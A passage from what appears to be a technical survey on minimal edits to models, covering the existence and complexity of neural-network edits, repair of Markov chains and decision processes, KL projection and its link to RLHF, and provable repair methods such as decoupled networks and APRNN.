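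For most specifications with weak inequalities, the parameters that satisfy them form a closed set. Such a specification can be written as g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set, where g is the satisfaction function applied to the network's output. For a fixed x, the output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its parameters. If the satisfaction function is also continuous, the parameters that meet the constraint at x form a closed set. The solution set is the intersection of these sets over all x, and any intersection of closed sets is closed. The solution set is therefore closed even when the specification covers a region with infinitely many inputs, provided that the restrictions on the allowed changes also define a closed set.

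The argument can fail when the specification contains a strict inequality, as it did for the toy network, because a sequence of valid edits may converge to a model that violates the specification. Classifier labels are usually defined with a strict inequality: the winning label must score strictly higher than the others. Goldberger and colleagues define labels this way and want the toy network's first output to be greater than its second, but their linear program requires only y₁ ≥ y₂, so the edited network's label depends on how the software breaks ties. Requiring the small margin suggested earlier makes the set of valid edits closed again.

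Measuring distance in outputs can also leave no minimum, because the weights can grow without limit while the distance stays small. Suppose a network outputs 0 everywhere on [−1, 1], the specification requires an output of at least 1 at x = 0, and distance is the mean squared change in output over the interval. Three spare hidden units can add a triangular spike of height 1 that reaches zero at −w and w, at a squared distance of w/3. Narrowing the spike brings the distance closer to zero but makes the weights grow without limit. The distance never equals zero, because a continuous function that is at least 1 at x = 0 is also positive nearby. No closest model therefore exists, even though the specification allows an output of exactly 1. Bounding the weights or adding a penalty on their change restores the minimum.

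### Which linear edits are possible

For a linear layer, such as one weight matrix in a language model, linear algebra settles the question completely. Put its input vectors, the keys, in the columns of a matrix K and the required changes in its outputs in the columns of R. The edit D then has to satisfy

DK = R.

A solution exists if and only if Rv = 0 for every vector v with Kv = 0. The condition is necessary because Kv = 0 implies Rv = DKv = 0. It is sufficient because we can then define D by D(Kv) = Rv on combinations of keys and set it to zero on directions perpendicular to all the keys. This definition assigns only one output to each combination, since if Kv = Kv′, then K(v − v′) = 0, so R(v − v′) = 0 by the condition and Rv = Rv′.

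Every linear relation between the keys must also hold between the required changes. Consider a layer with two inputs and one output, so that D is a row of two numbers, and the keys (1, 0) and (2, 0). The second key is twice the first, so changes of 1 and 2 are possible, but changes of 1 and 1 are not. For changes of 1 and 1, the vector v = (2, −1) gives Kv = 0 but Rv = 1. If the keys are linearly independent, only v = 0 gives Kv = 0, and the layer can produce any R.

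An editor usually wants to leave old inputs alone as well. If the old keys are the columns of K₀, this adds the requirement DK₀ = 0. A single new key k can then receive a non-zero change r only if it lies outside the span of the old keys, i.e. only if it isn't a linear combination of them. If k = K₀u for some u, then Dk = DK₀u = 0, whatever D is. Otherwise, let k⊥ be the part of k perpendicular to all the old keys. The edit

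D = r k⊥ᵀ / ‖k⊥‖²

gives zero on every old key and r on k. Its L₂ size is ‖r‖/‖k⊥‖, which grows without limit as the new key approaches the span of the old ones. In the two-input layer, with a required change of 1, the outcomes are:

| Old keys | New key | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.01) | (0, 100) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | none |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) | none |

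The last row matters most in practice. Two independent old keys span the plane, so only D = 0 leaves the outputs for both unchanged, even though the new key differs from each of them. Likewise, a layer with n inputs allows no exact edit once n independent old keys are protected. Null-space methods for language models (covered in a later section) therefore have to treat some little-used directions as if the old keys did not use them at all.

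Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Residual Closure*, give the smallest size for a more general linear problem. List the weight changes in a vector d. Let Ad = 0 express the protected behaviour, Bd = r the required change and dᵀHd the size of the edit, where H is a positive definite matrix (with H = I, the size is the squared L₂ norm). Define

P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Aᵀ(AH⁻¹Aᵀ)†AH⁻¹ and S = BPBᵀ,

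where † denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also works for singular matrices. Multiplying any vector by P gives an edit that leaves the protected behaviour unchanged, and S describes which outputs such edits can move and how easily. An exact edit exists if and only if r lies in the range of S, meaning that r = Sz for some z. The smallest possible size is then

rᵀS†r.

In the table's example, with old key (1, 0) and new key (1, ε), P keeps only the second coordinate, and S = ε². The smallest size is r²/ε². For r = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 10,000, the square of the distance 100. At ε = 0 the edit is impossible, but S† is then zero and the formula returns 0, as if the edit required no change. For this reason Li and colleagues insist on checking the range condition first. The formula is ordinary linear algebra and doesn't depend on the paper's much broader theory of learning.

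Penalizing a missed change instead of forbidding it can hide whether an exact edit is impossible or just large. Suppose we minimize ½‖r − Bd‖² + ½dᵀHd over the edits d that protect old behaviour. The part of r that remains unachieved is then (I + S)⁻¹r. For r = 1, this is 0.9999 at ε = 0.01, where an exact edit exists, and 1 at ε = 0, where none does, so in both cases the user sees an edit that has done almost nothing.

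Whether an edit exists, and how large it must be, also depends on what the specification protects. Li and colleagues compare preserving the exact way a model produced its old behaviour with preserving only the behaviour itself. The looser requirement permits every edit that the stricter one does, and sometimes more, so it can allow an edit where none was possible, or a smaller one. It helps only if the additional edits affect the output that needs to change.

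For a whole network, A and B contain derivatives at the current weights, so the linear test is reliable only for small changes. On the input (3, 4), the toy network's first hidden unit is off. Small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, so the test finds no edit among those weights. But raising both weights by 1 switches the unit on and makes the two outputs equal. An edit of finite size can also change protected outputs even if it leaves them unchanged to first order.

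### Edits that a solver misses

Boetius and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which a plausible algorithm can run forever even though a nearest model exists. The model computes θ − x, the original has θ = 0, and the output must be non-negative for every x from 0 to 1, so the nearest solution is θ = 1. In each round, a verifier returns a counterexample and the program finds the smallest edit that corrects all the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2, then θ takes the same values and never passes 1/2. A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would end the loop after one correction. In their experiments on image, aircraft and other networks, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample caused no practical difficulty, so sequences like this one may be rare.

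In practice, a search can also end without settling whether a valid edit exists. Goldberger and colleagues ran a similar loop on the last layer of an ACAS Xu network and stopped it after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third edit. The run doesn't show that the layer has no valid edit, or even that the third edit was invalid.

Proving that a problem is infeasible requires ruling out every allowed edit. The vector v does this for linear layers, and a search guaranteed to find an edit whenever one exists can do it for other layers. Proving that an edit is the smallest possible likewise requires ruling out every closer edit. If a binary search on the distance uses a solver that sometimes misses edits, it gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance, because the solver may have missed a closer edit.

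### How hard verification and editing are

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the required computation grows with the size of the input. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear specification is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof. The original used the violating input itself as the short certificate that one exists, without showing that such an input can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. With these fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming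 can find a matching violating input if there is one.

The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic. Wurm starts with a formula that has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, where a clause holds if at least one of its three conditions on the variables holds. He builds a network with 4n + 2m + 1 units whose output on inputs of zeros and ones is the number of clauses that hold. Rounding any other input to zeros and ones never lowers the output. Some input therefore produces the output m exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, the problem takes polynomial time, because k units have at most 2ᵏ on-off patterns.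 For 300 units, however, 2ᵏ is about 10⁹⁰.

Editing for a finite list of inputs can stay at the same level of complexity as verification. If only one layer may change, Goldberger and colleagues turn the question of whether an edit exists within a given distance into a verification query, with the weight changes in place of the inputs. For a region specification, the question is whether there exist weights that satisfy the specification for all inputs in the region. Proposed weights are not a quickly checkable proof that such an edit exists, because checking them is itself a verification problem.

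Wurm's paper of September 2026 classifies this version, in which one must decide whether changing at most k parameters can make a network satisfy linear constraints on its outputs for every input in a polytope. If the new values must come from a finite grid of fractions, the problem lies in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains questions of the form "does there exist a short y such that for all short z …", where the remaining condition can be checked in polynomial time. To prove membership, one guesses the k parameters and their new values, then verifies the resulting network. If the new values may be any real numbers within linear constraints, the problem lies in the exists-forall theory of the reals, which covers questions of the same form about polynomial equations and inequalities in real variables.

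Both results are upper bounds. Wurm conjectures that the problems are complete for these classes, meaning they are as hard as any problem in those classes, but doesn't prove it. Editing is at least as hard as verification, because with k = 0 the question is whether the original network already satisfies the specification. It is still unknown whether editing is strictly harder.

Polynomials appear because parameters multiply activations. In verification the weights are constants, so each unit computes a linear function of its inputs before applying the ReLU. When the weights are also unknown, each connection multiplies two unknowns, and the degree of the products grows from layer to layer. Wurm studies this effect on its own in networks without ReLUs, where each unit outputs its weighted sum. The usual verification questions about these networks can be answered in polynomial time. But deciding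 whether some input and some parameters within given ranges together produce a bad output is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even when the ranges are very narrow. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial constraints has a real solution. The proof requires at least one parameter that several connections share, as in a convolutional network, and the case without sharing is open.

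The grid also matters when software searches over real numbers and then rounds the result. A minimal edit often sits exactly on the boundary of the specification, so rounding can undo it. In the toy network, lowering the two first-layer weights by 0.285 instead of 2/7 leaves label 2 with the higher score.

A related problem does reach the second level. In *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, Myrisiotis (2026) asks whether one can build a network from a given list of numbers, using each at most once as a weight or bias. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the output must stay within 1 of a given ReLU network's output everywhere in a box of inputs, even when the new network is a single linear unit. Matching two labelled examples exactly is already NP-complete. With freely chosen real weights, one could fit a single linear unit to two examples by solving two linear equations,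 so restricting the weights to a finite list can make a simple problem harder. This supports Wurm's conjecture only indirectly, because there is no original model to edit and no distance to minimize. Myrisiotis discloses that AI tools found almost all of the proofs, which makes independent checking more important than usual.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every verification problem exactly in polynomial time, and the same therefore holds for region edits. These results concern the worst network and specification of each size, so they don't give the running time for a particular aircraft controller, and a solver could still handle most real cases quickly.

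Some ReLU networks with carefully chosen weights remain hard to verify exactly even when those weights are made slightly irregular, as trained weights are. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves this for independent random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias. The proof starts from networks that encode formulas with m clauses, where either all the clauses can hold together or at least a tenth must fail. The maximum output is at least m/60 above a threshold in one case and at least m/60 below it in the other. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), so a verifier that was always correct and fast on average for every noisy network would yield a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to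 verify.

Restricting which edits are allowed can make the problem solvable in polynomial time. Elimination solves DK = R, and when only the last layer may change, a linear program can find edits that make the outputs for a finite list of inputs satisfy linear constraints. Such restrictions may exclude the smallest valid edit, or every valid edit, so failing to find one under them is little evidence that no edit to the network would work. Relaxations for region specifications, which a later section describes, instead replace the specification with a stricter one that is easier to solve. Any edit they return is valid, but a valid edit may exist even when they find none.

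## Editing Markov chains and probability distributions

Researchers posed the minimal-edit problem for Markov chains about a decade before posing it for neural networks. A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other state. These probabilities are the chain's parameters, so the effect of an edit is easier to follow than in a neural network.

Suppose that each attempt to send a message delivers it with probability 0.6, leads to a retry with probability 0.3 and loses it with probability 0.1. Delivery after k retries has probability 0.3ᵏ · 0.6, and summing over k gives a total delivery probability of 0.6/(1 − 0.3) = 6/7 ≈ 0.857. Suppose the specification requires this total to be at least 0.9.

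One edit moves probability x from loss to delivery. This requires (0.6 + x)/0.7 ≥ 0.9, so x must be at least 0.03. Another moves y from loss to retry. This requires 0.6/(0.7 − y) ≥ 0.9, so y must be at least 1/30. The second edit is slightly larger because a retried message still gets lost one time in ten. A third edit moves probability from retry to delivery and leaves loss alone. It reaches 0.9 only after moving the whole 0.3, which eliminates retries.

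### Offsets and rational functions

*Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2011) turned such calculations into a general method. The analyst adds an offset to each probability that may change. Each offset is a linear combination of some parameters v, and the offsets out of any state sum to zero, so the probabilities still sum to one. The edit may not create or remove a transition, which rules out the third edit above. An older version of the problem concerns systems without probabilities, where an edit does add or remove transitions. *Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) requires the fewest such changes.

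Parametric model checking then computes the probability in the specification as a function of v. It describes all successful paths by a regular expression and translates the expression into arithmetic: alternatives add, successive steps multiply, and a loop with probability r contributes 1/(1 − r). With both x and y as parameters, the message chain gives

f(x, y) = (0.6 + x)/(1 − (0.3 + y)).

The result, f(v), is always a rational function of the parameters v, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The editing problem becomes a nonlinear program that minimizes a cost g(v) while requiring f(v) to meet the bound and every changed probability to stay strictly between 0 and 1. The cost is usually a weighted sum of squares of the parameters.

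For the message, the bound reduces to x + 0.9y ≥ 0.03. The edit that satisfies it with the smallest x² + y² is x ≈ 0.0166 and y ≈ 0.0149. This sum is about 0.0005, compared with 0.0009 when x alone changes. The sum leaves out the fall in the loss probability, which is x + y. Including that fall as well would give a slightly different edit, so the solution depends on how the analyst sets up the offsets.

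Bartocci and colleagues illustrate the weights with a procedure that simulates a die by tossing a fair coin at least three times. The specification lowers the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to at most 1/8, and the edit may bias three coins separately. With equal weights, the coins' probabilities of landing on the side that leads to a 1 fall from 0.5 to 0.458, 0.444 and 0.470. Weighting changes to the first coin ten times as heavily as changes to the third, and changes to the second five times as heavily, gives 0.488, 0.466 and 0.394. The specification doesn't constrain the other faces, and the first edit raises the probability of a 4, 5 or 6 from 0.5 to 0.542.

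A more practical case is an attack that makes an internet name server store a false address. The attacker has to guess the identification number of a pending query, and the server can make this harder by also choosing a port number at random. Bartocci and colleagues computed how many port numbers the server needs to keep the probability of a successful attack at or below 0.05. The answer rose from 5 to 47 as requests rose from 1 to 10. Deriving the rational function took 0.39 seconds for the smallest model, with 10 states, and almost nine hours for the largest, with 14,992. The optimization afterwards didn't slow down as the models grew.

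The solver searches locally, starting from zero offsets, so its failure to find an edit doesn't prove that none exists. Sometimes this can be proved another way. In one example in the paper, the probability is (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3), which is never below 2/3, so no v can meet an upper bound of 0.3. More generally, finding a non-negative combination of the constraints that fails for every v in the allowed range proves that the constraints can't all hold together.

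### Small offsets with large effects

Bartocci and colleagues also prove that the edited chain is ε-bisimilar to the original, where ε is the largest offset. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues, in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models*, take this to mean that every path probability changes by at most ε. This bound holds for a single step, but the probability of a longer path can change by more. If two successive steps each have probability 0.9 and an edit raises both to 0.95, the path's probability rises from 0.81 to 0.9025, an increase of nearly twice the 0.05 offset.

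Loops can amplify an edit much more. Suppose each attempt to send a message delivers it with probability 0.006, loses it with probability 0.004 and leads to a retry with probability 0.99. The message eventually arrives with probability 0.6, but moving only 0.003 from loss to delivery raises this to 0.9. So a small parameter distance doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour here either, even though the parameters are probabilities.

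### Decision processes and changes of structure

In a Markov decision process, each state offers a choice of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. A specification must hold however the actions are chosen. Suppose an opponent decides which of two routes a message takes. The guaranteed probability of arrival is the smaller of two rational functions, and which one is smaller may change with the offsets. Because a single rational function may not be enough, *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Hahn and colleagues, 2013) approximates the minimal edit.

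The first method divides the space of offsets into boxes. A constraint solver tries to prove that the specification holds throughout a box or fails throughout it, and the method splits any box that remains undecided. Among the boxes where the specification holds, the corner with the smallest change gives an upper bound on the minimal change, and the undecided boxes give a lower bound. The second method samples offsets at random and moves towards small ones that satisfy the specification, which is faster but gives no lower bound.

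One test compared the methods on a model of a virus spreading through a network of nine computers. An attacker who chose well needed 16 attacks on average to reach the far corner, and the specification required that average to be at least 20. The edit could raise two detection probabilities from 0.5, and its size was the sum of the squared increases. The box method took two minutes and found an edit of size 0.0204. The best sampling method, which imitates a flock of birds, took about four to six seconds and found edits of size 0.0200 to 0.0204 in five runs. Sampling found edits as good as the box method's here, but only the box method can show how much smaller an undiscovered edit might be.

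Larger chains need other shortcuts. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues propose one that avoids the heavy computations. In *Model Repair Revamped*, Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019) mention two more: replacing the nonlinear program with a series of convex ones, and editing a simplified version of the chain.

Češka and colleagues also drop the rule that an edit must keep the same transitions. The analyst lists a finite number of possible destinations for some transitions, and each combination of choices defines one candidate chain. Deciding whether any candidate satisfies a bound is NP-complete. One of their two methods tests a candidate and, if the candidate fails, extracts a small part of the chain that already violates the bound. Every other candidate containing that part must also fail, so the method discards them without building them. The other method analyses groups of candidates together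 and splits a group when the result is inconclusive.

In a test with over 300,000 candidate controllers for a power-management system, their approach took under 20 minutes to show that none met three requirements together. Checking the candidates one by one took more than 20 hours. Each candidate can also have a penalty, so the same search can look for the edit with the lowest penalty, though that edit is minimal only among the listed candidates.

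### Changing the model or changing the data

If a chain was learned from data, another option is to correct the data and learn the chain again. Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues call the two approaches model repair and data repair. Data repair looks for the smallest change to the training set that makes the learned model satisfy the specification. It is retraining by the definition used here, although it also solves a minimization problem.

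Suppose the message chain's probabilities came from 3,000 attempts, of which 1,800 delivered the message, 900 led to a retry and 300 lost it. Deleting 100 of the 300 loss records raises the probability of eventual delivery to 1,800/2,000 = 0.9. Relearning changes all three probabilities, from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.621, 0.310 and 0.069. Data repair minimizes the number of deleted records, not the difference between the old and new models.

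Ghosh and colleagues tried both approaches on a simulated car that comes up behind a slower one. In the learned chain, the car reduced speed with probability 0.18. Model repair raised this above 0.8 with two offsets, of about 0.36 and 0.06. No values of the same two offsets could bring the probability below 0.1, but data repair did. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper on decision processes, has a similar result for a network of sensors that pass messages to a base station. Model repair limited the expected number of attempts to deliver a message to 40 by applying offsets of −0.045 and −0.04 to the probabilities that sensors ignore a message. Offsets to these probabilities could not meet a limit of 19 attempts, but data repair did.

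Model repair failed in both tests because it had only two parameters, so these results don't show that data repair can do more in general. A chain learned by maximum likelihood has transition probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. Reweighting individual transitions in the data can therefore produce any positive probabilities for the transitions that occur there. Model repair can produce the same probabilities by adding offsets, if every probability may change.

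The sensor result also shows a risk of data repair. The repair gave failed forwarding attempts a weight of 0.00001 relative to successful ones. That raised the learned probability of forwarding from 0.4 to above 0.9999, while the probability that two of the sensors ignore a message fell from 0.5 to 0.05. If the failures really happened, the new model satisfies the specification because the repair nearly removed them from the data, and the physical network is as slow as before.

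Data repair therefore makes sense when we have independent reason to think some records are wrong, and it can also help find them. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) look for the fewest label changes that make the retrained model correct on a few trusted examples, then pass the suspect labels to human experts. This is hard for most models because evaluating each candidate change to the data requires retraining the model.

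Model repair is preferable when the data are right but the behaviour they record isn't good enough, and someone can change the probabilities in the real system. For example, the operator of a name server can choose the number of ports. If a probability describes something outside anyone's control, editing it only makes the model wrong, and it may be better to weaken the requirement. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska do this in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off* by giving each revision a penalty and balancing it against the probability of success.

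### The closest distribution in KL divergence

Offsets depend on the choice of parameters. One can avoid this by editing the distribution over whole outcomes directly. Let p be the original distribution, f a numerical property of an outcome and c the required average of f. The KL projection of p is the distribution q that minimizes

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) subject to Σ q(x)f(x) = c.

The edited distribution comes first here, the reverse of the order De Cao and colleagues use. To find a candidate, introduce multipliers λ for the average and μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − λf(x) + μ = 0, so

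q(x) = p(x)·exp(λf(x))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and λ makes the average equal c. With finitely many outcomes, such a λ exists whenever c lies strictly between the smallest and largest values of f among outcomes that p allows.

To confirm that q is the minimum, take any other distribution r with the same average c. Then

KL(r‖p) − KL(r‖q) = Σ r(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) = λc − log Z.

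The right-hand side is the same for every such r, and setting r = q shows that it equals KL(q‖p). Hence KL(r‖p) = KL(q‖p) + KL(r‖q). The last term is positive unless r = q, so q is closer to p than any other such r.

For the message, let an outcome be the whole history of attempts, and let f be 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The projection must raise the probability of arrival from 6/7 to 0.9. It multiplies the probability of every successful history by 0.9/(6/7) = 1.05 and that of every unsuccessful one by 0.1/(1/7) = 0.7, so exp(λ) = 1.05/0.7 = 1.5. A successful history with k retries now has probability 0.3ᵏ · 0.63, and an unsuccessful one 0.3ᵏ · 0.07. The result is again a Markov chain, the same one produced by the first edit, which moved 0.03 from loss to delivery. The table compares it with the other ways of reaching 0.9.

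| Edit | Delivery | Retry | Loss | KL divergence over histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss to delivery (the KL projection) | 0.630 | 0.300 | 0.070 | 0.0082 |
| Deleting 100 records of losses | 0.621 | 0.310 | 0.069 | 0.0086 |
| Smallest x² + y² | 0.617 | 0.315 | 0.069 | 0.0090 |
| Loss to retry | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.0121 |

If the specification requires arrival with probability 1, λ grows without limit and the projection tends to p conditioned on arrival. The chain then delivers with probability 0.7 and retries with probability 0.3. Its KL divergence from p is only log(7/6) ≈ 0.15, but this edit deletes a transition, which Bartocci and colleagues forbid.

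The projection can remove outcomes but cannot add them. If p gives an outcome probability zero, multiplying by an exponential leaves it at zero. Any q that gives the outcome positive probability is infinitely far from p, so a constraint that requires the outcome has no solution at a finite distance. The projection can raise a tiny positive probability, however. Increasing an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten requires a divergence of only about 1.75, although the exponential factor must be about 110 million.

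Ghosh and colleagues use the projection to correct the reward that guides a decision process. They multiply the probability of each trajectory by a factor that shrinks with every rule it breaks, then estimate a new reward from the result. The second step may lose some of the correction, because reweighting trajectories can also change the environment's transition probabilities, and a new reward changes only the choice of actions. Their driving example doesn't test for this loss. It makes the smallest change to the reward weights that stops the car from hitting a van, raising one weight from 0.29 to 0.39.

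### From the ideal distribution to a language model

A language model defines a distribution over texts by giving a probability to each next token. The projection of this distribution has a next-token form too. If s is the text so far and t a possible next token, then

q(t | s) = p(t | s)·V(st)/V(s),

where V(s) is the average of exp(λf) over all the ways in which the original model might complete s. In the message chain V is easy to compute, and it is the same after a retry as at the start, which is why the retry probability stayed at 0.3. For text the average covers far too many completions to compute exactly, so developers train a network to imitate q.

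Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in training language models, does this with a penalty instead of a constraint. It maximizes the average of a reward R minus β·KL(q‖p), where p is the model before this stage. Writing q* for the reweighted distribution p·exp(R/β)/Z, one can rearrange this objective into

β log Z − β·KL(q‖q*).

The best q is therefore q*, and β determines its average reward. Training ends at a different distribution because the network may be unable to represent q* and the optimization is imperfect.

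The remaining divergence limits how far the trained network can miss the requirement. If f lies between 0 and 1 and KL(q‖q*) = δ, then by Pinsker's inequality the averages of f under q and q* differ by at most √(δ/2). With δ = 0.02 the difference can be as large as 0.1, so a network imitating a distribution that meets a requirement of 0.9 might achieve only 0.8. A small δ also permits some loss of variety. If a network never produced a set of texts with total probability 0.1 under q*, and kept the rest in proportion, its divergence would be only log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. Training is also harder when the original model almost never produces the required texts, because the training samples will then include hardly any of them.

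## Provable edits for a finite list of inputs

For a Markov chain, the probability that the specification constrains can be written as a single formula in the offsets. A ReLU network's output has no such single formula in the weights, because changing a weight can switch units on or off, which changes the formula. This makes it hard to compute an exact minimal edit even for a handful of inputs. Three methods still return an edit with a proof that it corrects every listed input. Each edit is also provably the smallest among those its method considers, but no method considers every possible edit.

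### Turning the edit into a verification query

Goldberger and colleagues build a new network whose inputs are the changes to the original network's weights, so a verifier that searches for inputs can be used to find an edit.

The method edits one chosen layer. It first runs the listed input through the layers before it, which don't change, so the vector v that reaches the edited layer is constant. If W is the layer's weight matrix and E is the change, the layer computes ReLU(Wv + Ev). Only E is unknown, so the layer can be treated as an ordinary ReLU layer that takes E as its input, with weights from v and biases from Wv. The later layers of the original network follow unchanged. For the toy network and the input (3, 4), the four first-layer changes a, b, c and d become the inputs, and the hidden units apply the ReLU to the earlier expressions 3a + 4b − 5 and 3c + 4d + 2.

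The verifier searches for values between −δ and δ that make y₁ ≥ y₂. If it finds some, they are the edit. If it proves none exist, no change to this layer within δ meets the specification. Binary search on δ then converges to the smallest edit to the chosen layer, regardless of which units the edit switches on or off, though a change spread over two layers could be smaller.

For several listed inputs, the new network contains one copy for each, all sharing the same E, so it grows quickly as inputs are added. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs, correcting 100 images by editing the first layer would require a verifier to handle 117,600 unknown weight changes and 15,000 ReLUs. Editing the output layer instead leaves 1,500 unknowns and no ReLUs, and the problem becomes a linear program when the size of the change is measured by the L∞ norm. Goldberger and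 colleagues edited only output layers in their experiments.

One experiment measured how hard it is to erase watermarks from such a classifier. A set of watermarks is δ-resilient if every network within distance δ of the original still gives each watermark its intended label. Changing the label of one watermark took an L∞ change of 0.30 to 0.38, or an L₁ change of 22 to 36, depending on the watermark. These figures overstate resilience if a smaller change to the first layer would also change the label, as it does in the toy network.

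Removing several watermarks at once under L∞ did far more damage than removing one. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to an average of 59% when five watermarks were removed, and to 9%, no better than guessing, when 25 were removed. Goldberger and colleagues conclude that 100 watermarks are enough to protect this network, but their L₁ results suggest otherwise. L₁ edits that removed five watermarks left accuracy at 86% on average, and one L₁ edit removed 80 of the 100 without a significant loss of accuracy. Someone trying to erase the watermarks would presumably use L₁ edits.

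In the other experiment, the repair of an aircraft network was left unfinished. The first two edits each changed one weight, by about 0.002 and 0.003, and the third changed two. The counterexamples lay far apart, which may explain why correcting one did not remove the others.

### Separating the activation pattern from the values

A weight in a ReLU network helps determine which units are active and sets the values those units pass on. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) use a separate copy of the weights for each of these functions and call the result a decoupled network.

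The first copy, the activation channel, is the original network. It processes the input and records which units are on. The second copy, the value channel, processes the same input with its own weights and produces the final output. Each unit in the value channel passes on its value, whether positive or negative, if the matching unit in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero otherwise. While the two copies are identical, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original.

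An edit changes one layer of the value channel, so it cannot alter the activation pattern of any input. With the pattern fixed, every later step is linear, and the output for a listed input x is

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ.

Δ lists the weight changes, and the Jacobian Jₓ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to those weights. The formula is exact here for changes of any size, whereas in an ordinary network it is an approximation for small changes. A requirement AₓN′(x) ≤ bₓ therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities in Δ. Solving one linear program with the inequalities for all listed inputs gives the smallest Δ that satisfies them, or proves that no Δ does.

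The same program can minimize L₁, for which Goldberger and colleagues needed a verifier. It represents each change as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimizes the sum of all these numbers. The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh if each unit in the value channel uses the tangent to the function at the point the activation channel computed.

In the toy network, only the second hidden unit is on for the input (3, 4). Suppose the specification is y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1. The smallest L∞ edit to the first value layer lowers both weights into the second unit by 2.05/7 ≈ 0.29. The unit's value becomes −0.05, which an ordinary ReLU would replace with zero, and the outputs become (0.05, −0.05). An ordinary first-layer edit must instead switch on the first unit, which takes a change of 0.72.

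The drawback of this freedom is that the edited network's outputs can jump, which an ordinary ReLU network's cannot. The second unit switches off where x₂ exceeds 2x₁. In the original network, its value shrinks to zero at the line x₂ = 2x₁. After the edit, its value near (1, 2) is about −0.88 on one side of the line and zero on the other, so the outputs jump from (0.88, −0.88) to (0, 0).

"Minimal" here means the smallest change to one chosen layer of the value channel. If the linear program has no solution, editing another layer may still work, and so may an ordinary edit to the same layer. No activation function follows a linear output layer, so editing it in the value channel is equivalent to an ordinary edit, and the edited weights can be used directly in the original network.

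Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they restricted to nine classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary validation images but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that such networks commonly misclassify. They tried to correct 100, 200, 400 and then all 752 of these photographs by editing each of ten layers in turn. Editing any one of the layers could correct up to 400 photographs. Seven layers could each be edited to correct all 752, two provably could not, and the run for the remaining layer timed out.

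With the best layer, the edits lowered accuracy on the ordinary images by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning all the layers until the model classified every listed image correctly lowered it by 8.2 to 15.4 points. Fine-tuning only one layer, with a penalty on large changes and early stopping, did not lower accuracy but left at least 72% of the listed images misclassified.

The comparison somewhat favours the provable method. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer by its accuracy on the same validation images, only about 500 in all. Edits to early layers did much more damage. The best edit for all 752 images took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 and 153 minutes for two settings of fine-tuning, but trying all ten layers in turn took over four hours.

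They also report correcting more than 150,000 points on the aircraft network in under thirty seconds, whereas Goldberger and colleagues took several days to correct three. However, Goldberger and colleagues also had to verify a whole five-dimensional region, while the 150,000 points came from ten two-dimensional slices.

### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network takes longer to run than the original, and existing verifiers may not support it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) also uses a linear program, but its tool, APRNN, returns an ordinary network with the same layers as the original.

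The unknowns are the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. A bias is added to a unit's value and never multiplies another unknown, so it keeps the expressions linear. For each listed input, APRNN records which units are on in the original network. It then goes through the edited part of the network layer by layer and adds an activation condition for every unit:

- If the unit was on, its new value before the ReLU must be at least zero, and the program uses that value as its output.
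- If the unit was off, its new value before the ReLU must be negative, and the program uses zero as its output.

If an edit satisfies these conditions, the edited model's outputs match the linear expressions. The program adds the specification as a constraint and minimizes a combined norm of the parameter changes and the output changes on the listed inputs. The resulting edit is therefore minimal in this combined norm, among edits to the chosen weights and biases that keep one activation pattern for each listed input.

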